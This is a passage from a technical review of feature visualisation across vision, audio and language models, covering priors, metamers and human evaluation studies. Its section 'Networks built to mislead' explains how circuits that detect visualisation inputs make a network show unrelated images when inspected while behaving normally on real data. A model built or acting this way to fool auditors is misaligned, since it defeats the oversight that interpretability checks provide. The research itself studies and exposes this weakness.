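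Their alternative, ProbeGAN, trains a new GAN with activation maximisation as part of its objective. One discriminator covers the classes present in the image collection. Another assesses images of all classes without regard to class, which keeps the unseen ones natural. Zhang and colleagues deliberately remove the target class from the collection so that the generator must get its features from the classifier, and whatever identifies the class in the picture reflects what the classifier has learned. They report much better images of unseen classes than earlier methods produced.

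A pretrained generator doesn't always fail in this way. DGN-AM produced ballrooms, which were not among its generator's training classes either. Its code describes features that can occur in many kinds of scene, which may make new combinations easier than they are for a GAN that has learned a fixed set of classes. ProbeGAN's approach also has the drawback that the generator is no longer a separate part that can be attached to any classifier. *Generator Born from Classifier* (2023) goes further and derives a generator from the classifier alone, using a theory of which solutions gradient descent tends to reach, so it needs no additional images.

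### When one prior can serve several networks

A researcher can reuse a prior only if its output can be fed into the new network. This is easy with images, because resizing a photograph changes it little and gradients can pass through the resizing step. MACO's table of magnitudes has to be calculated only once for each image size. But a matching format isn't enough, as DGN-AM's weaker results on GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 showed.

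Spectrograms are less interchangeable. The GAN that Mishra and colleagues trained can work with another music classifier if that classifier uses the same sampling rate, windows, frequency bands and scaling. The GAN produces 80 bands, while the speech recogniser that Krug and Stober studied takes 128. Stretching 80 bands to 128 wouldn't restore the missing detail, and converting the spectrogram to a waveform and back would require estimating the phases.

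For text, the target and the fluency model need the same tokenizer, because EPO uses the gradients of the activation and the fluency score with respect to the same choice of token. If the target splits "sandwich" into "sand" and "wich" while the fluency model treats it as one token, replacing "wich" is a single swap for the target. But the fluency model has no such token, so its gradient can't be used to estimate how the swap would affect fluency. A program could still convert each finished candidate to ordinary text and have the fluency model score it with its own tokens, which would help EPO choose between candidates but not propose them.

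DEXTER has the same mismatch, because BERT and CLIP's text encoder have different vocabularies. A table of zeros and ones maps each BERT token to the identical CLIP token. A BERT token without a counterpart gets a row of zeros, which gives Stable Diffusion nothing meaningful to draw, so the search moves away from such tokens. This keeps the gradient intact but limits the search to tokens that both vocabularies contain. A language model that serves as its own prior, as Pythia-12B did, avoids the problem, and ADAPT likewise takes likely tokens from the model under study.

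## Does the result show the network or the prior?

The prior that makes a synthetic input readable may also be the source of what people see in it, as Nguyen and colleagues warn in their 2019 survey. For example, DGN-AM's image for the class "lawn mower" contains grass. In the paper that introduced DGN-AM, Nguyen and colleagues say that such grass makes them more confident that the neuron has learned to respond to it. But the generator learned from photographs, where lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so the grass may come from the generator.

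If a mower on grass and a mower on concrete activated the neuron equally, the generator and the penalty on the code would determine which one appeared. If the grass appeared, it would come from the prior, like the irrelevant component in the earlier Gaussian example. A prior can also hide what excites the neuron, as with the generator that might produce a horse instead of a zebra because its training data had no zebras.

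### One generator, several altered networks

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether DGN-AM's generator forces whole objects, natural colours and sharp detail onto every image. They trained three new networks with CaffeNet's design, each with 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the other half altered ones. For one network, they cut the photographs into quarters and shuffled the pieces. For another, they reordered the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green. For the last, they blurred the photographs.

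They then ran DGN-AM on the output units of all three networks, using the original generator. Units for ordinary classes often produced coherent objects with realistic colours and sharp detail, while units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. Because the generator was the same throughout, these differences must come from the networks.

The test was easy in one respect, because each altered class had an ordinary counterpart and the network could tell the two apart only by the alteration. Training therefore had to make the units sensitive to it. Grass around a mower may affect the activation much less, which would leave the generator more freedom to add it. The researchers also judged the images by eye and didn't measure how faithfully each one reproduced its alteration.

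Another experiment concerned images that showed only part of an object, such as patches of a dog's fur. Nguyen and colleagues took five classes with this problem: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. They moved the photographs with a standard, complete view into five new classes and trained a network on all 1,005 classes. The units for the new classes produced images of whole buses with wheels and windows, and of terriers standing on their feet. The units for the remaining photographs still produced partial views.

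Standard views made up only 2% of the original school bus photographs and 18% of the cups. In five classes for which DGN-AM drew complete objects, they made up between 19% and 49%. The partial views therefore seem to reflect what the network learned from its photographs, rather than the generator being unable to draw a whole bus.

Both experiments keep the prior fixed and change what the network has learned, so they are good evidence about differences between units. A feature that appears in every image could still come from either the network or the prior. The survey also suggests a practical use for the colour result. If a program accidentally swapped the colour channels before the photographs reached the network, the synthetic images could reveal the fault even if the network's accuracy did not.

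### Activity in the layers before the target

A synthetic input could excite the target while producing unusual activity in the layers before it. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) proposes checking for this by giving the network a synthetic image for a class and a photograph of the same class, then calculating the Spearman correlation between the two sets of activations in each layer. The correlation is 1 if the layer's units have the same order, from least to most active, for both images, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The paper rescales the results so that 0 is the usual similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the usual similarity between photographs of the same class.

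They tested an unmodified Inception-V1, also called GoogLeNet, on ten classes, with ten images per class made by the Fourier method. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a synthetic cat and a photograph of a cat produced activity no more alike than photographs of a pizza and a cat would. The researchers also tried two other collections of photographs, one of which shares no classes with ImageNet. Photographs of the same class still produced much more similar activity than the synthetic images did, so an ordinary change of dataset doesn't explain the result.

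Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation doesn't explain how networks process natural images. They tested only one way of making images and the output units of one network, so their conclusion is broader than their evidence. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) obtained much higher similarity with a different search. Their method uses no trained generator. It starts from random pixels and adjusts them until every class is about equally probable. It then raises the chosen class's logit while penalising differences between adjacent pixels and randomly rotating, scaling and shifting the image.

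Tagade and Rumbelow compared the activations with the average for 100 photographs of the class. The Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the activations, so a synthetic image that gave (50, 20, 8, 1) would match a photograph that gave (9, 4, 2, 0) perfectly. They therefore also added up the absolute differences, which come to 64 in this example. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the class average, across all layers and 11 classes.

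| Input | ResNet-18 | Inception-V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic image | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Photograph of the same class | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Photograph of another class | 0.41 | 0.40 |

Measured by absolute difference, the synthetic images were closer to the class average than individual photographs were in 55 of ResNet-18's 67 layers and 150 of Inception-V1's 223. Tagade and Rumbelow also applied the Fourier method to three classes on ResNet-18. The Fourier images had correlations of 0.22 to 0.33, compared with 0.53 to 0.61 for images from their own method. The Fourier scores were below the average for photographs of the wrong class, which agrees with the finding of Geirhos and colleagues.

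An image that combines the typical features of a class can be closer to the class average than any one photograph, so it is not very remarkable for a generated image to score higher than real photographs. Similarly, if two people are 160 and 180 centimetres tall, someone who is 171 centimetres tall is closer to their average than either of them is.

The researchers also tuned their method on the measure they report. They tried 125 combinations of rotation, scaling and shifting, and kept the one with the highest Spearman correlation. However, they tuned only on goldfish with ResNet-18, and goldfish weren't among the 11 test classes. The good results on other classes and on Inception-V1 suggest that the improvement isn't limited to the case they tuned on.

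Even a perfect similarity score wouldn't show that a feature comes from the network. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass could activate the inner layers normally and still mislead people about what the unit responds to. A strong prior makes such an image more likely, so it can raise the score while making the explanation worse. VITAL should score well on this check because it builds images to match the inner activations of real ones.

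Tagade and Rumbelow also used their images to predict ResNet-18's mistakes, which is more relevant to whether the images show the network or the prior. The image for "academic gown" contained a prominent light-skinned face, and the image for "mortarboard", the square cap worn with a gown, contained a much fainter face. They predicted that the network would recognise gowns better on lighter-skinned people and would mistake some mortarboards for gowns when a face was present. On photographs from the internet, it recognised 72.5% of gowns on lighter-skinned people and 60% on darker-skinned people. It recognised 92.3% of mortarboards in photographs without a face and 70.5% in those with one, where the average probability it gave to "academic gown" was 0.25 instead of 0.05.

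A gap of 12.5 percentage points could easily be chance with the 50 photographs they say they collected for each skin-tone group. The gap for mortarboards is larger, but they don't say how many photographs it is based on. Someone who knows what graduation photographs look like might also have made both predictions without seeing the synthetic images. Still, the prior plays no part in how the network classifies a new photograph, so a correct prediction of this kind can't come from the prior alone.

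### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues also built networks whose synthetic images are unrelated to their normal behaviour. In one example, they start with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They train a small classifier E to output 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from any stage of a visualisation search. A few extra units then in effect compute

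B = max(0, D − kE),
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E)),
A = B + C,

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During a search, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. Maximising A therefore produces a doughnut, although among photographs A responds to feathers and not to doughnuts.

The researchers added such a circuit for every output unit of Inception-V1, so that visualising one unit produced another unit's image. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because E identified 99.5% of images correctly. They could also make a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a fixed pattern.

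"Don't trust your eyes" manipulates the activation maximisation images of a ResNet-50 without using a classifier to tell synthetic images from natural ones. It adds a component to each of the 512 units in one layer, and this component stays at zero for natural images. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than natural ones, which switches the component on, and it then dominates the search for an image that maximises the unit's activation. All 512 units gave nearly identical images, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

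These experiments show that correct behaviour on photographs doesn't guarantee an accurate visualisation. The researchers built the fooling circuits deliberately, so the experiments don't show that ordinary training creates them. The risk matters most to an auditor examining a network that someone else trained and might have altered. The experiments also targeted a search with hand-designed priors. Images from a very realistic generator might be harder for E to detect, although a dishonest developer could retrain E on them. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their method doesn't address fooling circuits.

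Geirhos and colleagues support the experiments with a theorem about what can be learned about a function from its extremes. For example, two units might each take a single number between 0 and 1 as input. The first stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.5, then rises steadily to 1. The second rises steadily to 1 by 0.5 and stays there. For both, an input of 0 gives the lowest activation and an input of 1 gives the highest. But at 0.5 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 1, so knowing only the extremes isn't enough to predict a unit's activation there.

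The theorem shows that neural networks in general include such pairs, as do simpler families, such as functions that only ever rise. Knowing the highest and lowest points therefore can't guarantee a correct prediction for every input, even about whether the activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. A guarantee is possible only if the researcher already knows a lot about the function, for example that it is a straight line in one variable.

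This worst-case result shows only that a misleading counterpart exists. Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training is likely to produce one. People can therefore do better than chance on particular networks without contradicting the result. Tagade and Rumbelow reply that ordinary test sets have the same weakness, because two networks that agree on every test example may differ on the next one. That is a fair reply to anyone who would reject visualisation because of the theorem alone. Geirhos and colleagues also extend their argument to the real examples that activate a unit most, so searching a dataset for those examples doesn't avoid the problem. The proof applies beyond images, to any input made of numbers in a fixed range, including a suitably scaled spectrogram.

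### Three readings of one BERT neuron

In text, the strongest activations have misled researchers about an unaltered network. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at those that most activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each collection on its own suggested a clear explanation of the neuron, but the explanations were unrelated.

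To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether each group held top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups of top examples for neurons, 82% of those for random directions in BERT's activation space, and 14% of the groups of random sentences. Random directions produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is weak evidence that a target has a meaning of its own. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

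Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours that share a topic. Annotators also differed in how many patterns they saw, from about 0.6 to 1.6 per direction. For certain neurons, though, the frequency of particular words rose or fell steadily with the activation in all four collections.

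These results come from dataset search, but a text prior can have a similar effect because it also favours one kind of text. With a fluency model trained mainly on Quora questions, a search on neuron 221 might well return a question about a song. Repeating the search from other random prompts wouldn't remove this preference, since every run would use the same fluency model.

The Pythia experiments have a related weakness, because Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B both as the target network and to score fluency. If the model assigns too high a probability to an odd phrase, that phrase can enter a prompt without activating the neuron, as "increa" did in later EPO experiments. Scoring the finished prompts with a different model would catch some of these cases, though models trained on similar text may produce the same errors.

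The prompt consists of real tokens, so anyone can run it through the network and confirm the activation. Thompson and colleagues replaced the tokens one at a time, which helps to separate those that activate the neuron from those that only make the text more fluent. This is easier than removing the grass from an image without changing the mower. A stronger fluency penalty wouldn't necessarily make the results more trustworthy. One purpose of the method is to explore how a model responds to text slightly outside its usual range, and a strong penalty would exclude that text.

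### What a generator of pop music leaves out

A prior can hide some of what a network responds to. Mishra and colleagues studied a singing detector using a generator trained only on pop songs. The generator probably couldn't produce a siren or a wolf's howl, so even if the detector responded strongly to those sounds, the search would return a pop excerpt with a clear voice. That excerpt would seem to confirm that the detector had learned to recognise singing. It also couldn't show whether the detector recognises opera or an unaccompanied lullaby.

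Mishra and colleagues compared upward and downward searches from the same code, but this doesn't reveal sounds the generator left out, because both searches stay within pop music. Their Fréchet-style distance wouldn't reveal them either, since the real excerpts it uses are also from pop songs. This mattered little for a detector whose purpose they already knew, but it would matter for a hidden unit. A researcher would have to play the network other kinds of recording, or train a generator on a much wider range of sounds, to find out what was missing.

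### Checks that work in any modality

A researcher can repeat the search on the same target with a different prior. For an image network, this could mean replacing a trained generator with a smoothness penalty. For an audio network, the researcher could use generators trained on different kinds of sound, and for a language model, fluency models trained on different kinds of text. A feature that appears with only one prior may well come from that prior. Bolukbasi and colleagues similarly recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Agreement between priors is stronger evidence about the network when the priors have little in common, because two generators trained on similar photographs could both add grass to an image of a lawn mower.

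Varying the prior's weight takes less work. If a feature fades as the weight falls while the activation rises, the prior probably supplied it. EPO already provides this comparison, because each run returns prompts at several levels of fluency. With a generator, the researcher can loosen the limits on the code, although the generator still restricts what can appear. This check can miss a distortion that stays the same at every weight, as in the earlier Gaussian example.

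Comparing inner activations with those of real inputs can show that a synthetic input activates the network in an unusual way. The comparison needs two baselines, one for real inputs of the same kind and one for unrelated inputs, because a correlation of 0.4 means little without them. For a hidden unit with no class label, the real inputs that excite it most can serve as the reference. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their check on every new visualisation method. A low score is a reason to distrust the result, but a high score doesn't rule out that the result reflects the prior, as the example of the cow on grass shows.

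The most direct check is to predict the target's response to new real inputs before running them through the network. The inputs should separate the suspected feature from what usually accompanies it. For the "lawn mower" unit, they could include a mower on concrete and a lawn with no mower. For a singing detector, they could include an unaccompanied voice and a band with no singer. For the "example" neuron in Pythia, they could include "for example" in many unrelated sentences.

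Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a conclusion about it, and this advice suits every modality. Nguyen and colleagues followed this approach when they erased the bird from a photograph and shuffled the frames of a real video. Testing a prediction would also expose the fooling circuit, because its synthetic image suggests that unit A detects doughnuts, but a photograph of a doughnut doesn't excite the unit.

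## Do people learn as much from it in each modality?

Researchers have tested synthetic images on people more thoroughly than synthetic sounds or text. For images, they have measured whether seeing them helps people predict how a unit will respond to something new. Soomro and colleagues asked listeners how clear synthetic speech was, and Graham and colleagues asked readers how fluent synthetic text was. A clear word or a fluent sentence may still leave people unsure what the unit detects, so these ratings are hard to compare with the results for images.

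### Predicting a unit's response from images

Borowski and colleagues asked people which of two photographs would excite a feature map more. They answered correctly 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% of the time with reference photographs. This first experiment had only ten participants, who saw nine reference images that strongly excited the feature map and nine that excited it very little. Without references, they did little better than guessing, so nearly everything they knew about the feature map came from the references. With reference photographs, people were also more confident and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner.

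A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images:

| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly exciting image | 64% | 73% |
| Nine strongly exciting and nine weakly exciting | 72% | 91% |

The extra examples added 18 percentage points for photographs but only 8 for synthetic images. The 72% score is ten points below the score for synthetic images in the first experiment, so neither score is very precise.

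Participants who already knew about convolutional networks did no better than the others. Feature maps that researchers had picked for their clear images were only slightly easier than randomly chosen ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. This partly answers the worry that published images are unusually good examples.

The two photographs in each question came from opposite ends of the feature map's range, which made the task easy. The harder test in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* used two copies of the same photograph, each with a square hiding a different part. One square lowered the unit's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

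People scored 67% with synthetic reference images, about the same as with other kinds of reference, and 60% with no references. The synthetic images therefore added only about seven points to what people could guess from the question itself. Ignoring the unit and always picking the copy in which the main object is less hidden would score about 63%. Two of the researchers who designed the task scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the public, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Participants did well on a unit that seemed to respond to black and yellow, but on most units they scored close to chance or just above it.

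Both studies used the Fourier method on Inception-V1, so their results may not apply to newer methods such as MACO and VITAL, whose images helped people more in later tests.

### Model metamers, a test of vision and hearing

The closest thing to a matched test of two modalities uses a related kind of synthetic input. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied model metamers, which produce nearly the same activations as a real input at a chosen layer. They made each one as follows:

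1. Run a photograph or recording through the network and save the layer's activations, A.
2. Start from random noise and calculate its activations, A′.
3. Change the noise by gradient descent to reduce ‖A − A′‖/‖A‖, for 24,000 steps.
4. Keep the result only if A′ matches A much better than the activations of random pairs of real inputs match each other, and the network puts both inputs in the same class.

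The layers after the chosen one receive almost the same numbers for the metamer and the original input, so the network's outputs for the two are almost the same. If the network discards only the differences that people also ignore when they recognise something, people should recognise the metamer too.

Like activation maximisation, the search starts from noise and follows gradients, but it matches activations instead of maximising them. Feather and colleagues deliberately used no prior, because a prior can make an input look natural and so hide a difference between the network and people. Their experiment therefore tests whether a gradient search alone produces something people can recognise, but it doesn't test what a generator would add.

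The tests of vision and hearing had similar designs:

| | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with standard training | 10 | 2 |
| What the search changes | Pixels | Waveform |
| Real inputs to match | 400 photographs | 400 two-second clips |
| Possible answers | 16 kinds of object | 793 words |
| Score from guessing | 6.25% | 0.13% |

About 20 people took part in each experiment. In the visual task, they saw an image for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. In the listening task, they typed the word they heard in the middle of the clip. Feather, Durango and colleagues had already used both tasks in a laboratory for *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019). Their participants recognised about 89% of the unaltered photographs and 86% of the unaltered words, so the tasks were about equally hard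 with real inputs.

In both modalities, people recognised fewer of the metamers from deeper layers. For images, their scores were close to chance at the deepest layers, where many of the metamers looked like noise. For speech, scores also fell sharply in both networks, and the metamers from late layers sounded like noise. The networks still classified the metamers the same way as the originals. Image networks trained without class labels gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to classifiers.

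The results don't show whether people learn more from synthetic images or synthetic sounds. Feather and colleagues point out that people can sometimes guess a badly distorted image correctly when they have only 16 answers to choose from. Guessing is much harder in the speech task, which has 793 possible words, although the surrounding words may help the listener. The image and speech networks also differ in design and training.

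The speech test avoids a difficulty of earlier audio work, in which an inaccurate conversion from spectrogram to audio could make a sound unrecognisable. The networks convert the waveform into a cochleagram, a picture of sound energy modelled on the inner ear, and the gradient passes back through this conversion. The search therefore produces a playable waveform directly, without a vocoder or a separate method for estimating phases.

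### Why matching a layer leaves so much noise

*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a calculation that helps explain why metamers from late layers look like noise. If an input consists of d numbers, and small changes to it can alter the layer's activations in r independent ways, then there are d − r independent directions in which a small change leaves the activations almost the same. The paper studies networks that take graphs, such as a set of articles and the links between them, but the calculation also applies to images.

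CaffeNet's input has about 155,000 numbers and its fc6 layer has 4,096 activations, so r can't be more than 4,096. At least 150,000 input directions therefore have almost no effect on fc6, and a search that starts from noise gets almost no signal to remove the noise along them. Activation maximisation usually leaves even more directions unconstrained, because its target is a single activation, which depends on only one direction at any given point.

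A prior can restrict this freedom. Feather and colleagues tried one on AlexNet, combining total variation with a penalty on extreme pixel values. People recognised more of the resulting metamers, but still far fewer than real photographs. The prior also made it harder to match the activations. With the strongest total variation penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers for AlexNet's first layer met the criteria for a match. The researchers didn't run the same test on speech, and they say it isn't obvious which penalty to use for audio.

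### Changing the network instead of the search

Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in both modalities. In this training, the network repeatedly learns to correctly classify examples with small changes chosen to make it misclassify them. Training with random changes of the same size didn't have the same benefit.

For speech, Feather and colleagues made the changes to either the waveform or the cochleagram. Changes to the waveform improved recognition in four of five comparisons with ordinary networks, and changes to the cochleagram helped more. Audio researchers therefore also have to choose which representation to alter during training. Even when the networks had the best training, people recognised metamers from late layers less often than real images or speech.

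Resistance to adversarial changes doesn't by itself explain the improvement. Among 25 adversarially trained image networks, the most resistant ones didn't reliably have the most recognisable metamers (ρ = 0.31, not statistically significant). Adversarial training also has a drawback for explaining an existing network, because the clearer images or sounds come from a different network, which may have learned different features.

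Feather and colleagues also ran each network's metamers through other networks. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, the other networks usually misclassified them too. The researchers conclude that much of what makes metamers unrecognisable is specific to the network that produced them.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove these peculiarities by matching several image networks at once. Their search runs for 40,000 steps, switching to the next network in rotation every ten steps. With four convolutional networks, the metamers remained recognisable at 80% of the networks' depth. Four transformers produced metamers that were neither recognisable nor natural. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images that scored poorly on recognisability.

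"Recognisability" here means the share of metamers that other networks, around 25 in most tests, put in the intended class. Lukas and colleagues didn't test people. They rely partly on the correlation that Feather and colleagues found between human and network recognition, but that correlation came from metamers made with one network at a time. A search that matches several convolutional networks might find patterns that such networks share and people don't, so the score could overstate how well people recognise the metamers. It can also understate this, since Lukas and colleagues observe that networks can misclassify images that remain clear to people.

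### What listeners and readers have tested

The metamer test by Feather and colleagues is stronger evidence about hearing than the other listening tests, because listeners had to identify each word without a hint. Soomro and colleagues showed raters the intended word, and Mishra and colleagues reported only informal listening. But unlike Feather and colleagues, both used a learned prior. None of the three studies had listeners use synthetic sounds to predict how a unit would respond to a new recording.

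Borowski and colleagues' design for images would also work for sound, but it would be harder for participants. A person can look over nine images in a few seconds and return to any of them. Nine two-second clips take 18 seconds to play, and the listener has to remember the first while hearing the last. People might therefore learn less from a set of sounds than from a set of images, even if each sound were as informative as each image.

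For text, Bäuerle and Wexler's search for an input that reproduces a whole layer of BERT is much like a search for a metamer. Readers can see that some of the substituted words are related to the originals. A search over text has to end in real tokens, so people can always read some of the result, whereas an image search can end in static. They may still misunderstand what the network responds to. Bäuerle and Wexler published examples but no test with readers.

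Cardoso and colleagues came closer to testing what readers learn, but their raters had already seen an explanation of each feature. In a prediction test, some readers would see synthetic prompts and others real excerpts, without the explanation, and both groups would predict which of two new sentences activates the feature more. EPO reaches higher activations than real text, but that doesn't show which group would predict better.

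It would also be a better test than asking readers whether they see a pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that different collections of text can suggest different patterns for the same neuron in BERT, so a reader could feel sure they understood the neuron and still predict its response to new text badly.

### Automatic labels for text and speech features

*Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence about text and speech. It examines CosyVoice3, a system that reads text aloud. The system's language model takes in text and produces 25 speech tokens for each second of sound, and other components turn those tokens into a waveform.

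Koriagin and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on this language model and found the 20 strongest activations of each feature. They called a feature textual if at least 80% of these fell on text tokens, audio if at least 80% fell on speech tokens, and mixed otherwise. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro then wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from its five strongest real examples, which were passages of text, one-second clips of speech, or both.

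To test a label, Gemini rated from 0 to 10 how well the label fitted other examples, some of which excited the feature and some of which came from different features. AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the VITAL experiments, is the chance that a random example that excites the feature gets a higher rating than a random example from a different feature, with ties counting as half. If the examples that excite the feature get ratings of 8, 6 and 3, and the others get 5 and 2, the example that excites the feature has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

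The main test covered 668 features of each kind from one layer:

| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Text | 0.921 |
| Audio | 0.653 |
| Mixed | 0.558 |

The labels for text features were much more reliable than those for audio features, and text labels were also more reliable in the other layers the researchers tested. But the examples differed in more than modality. In a text passage, a marker showed Gemini which token had activated the feature. A speech clip was centred on the right token but contained about 25 tokens, so Gemini had to work out which part of the sound mattered. Many text features also respond to a single word, such as "British" in a description of a speaker's accent, which makes their labels easy to check. Gemini may also be better at reading than at listening.

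Koriagin and colleagues acknowledge that using Gemini both to write and to test the labels could inflate the scores, and they didn't have people check the labels. The labels also came from real examples, not synthetic ones. Their results suggest that audio features are harder to describe in words, but don't show how much a person would learn from a synthetic sound.

Audio features can be important even when their labels score low. When the researchers strengthened a feature that Gemini had linked to laughter, the estimated probability of laughter in CosyVoice3's speech rose from 0.015 to 0.791. Other features changed how fast the voice spoke or whether it sounded male or female. Listeners can hear these effects directly, even when a one-sentence label describes the feature poorly.
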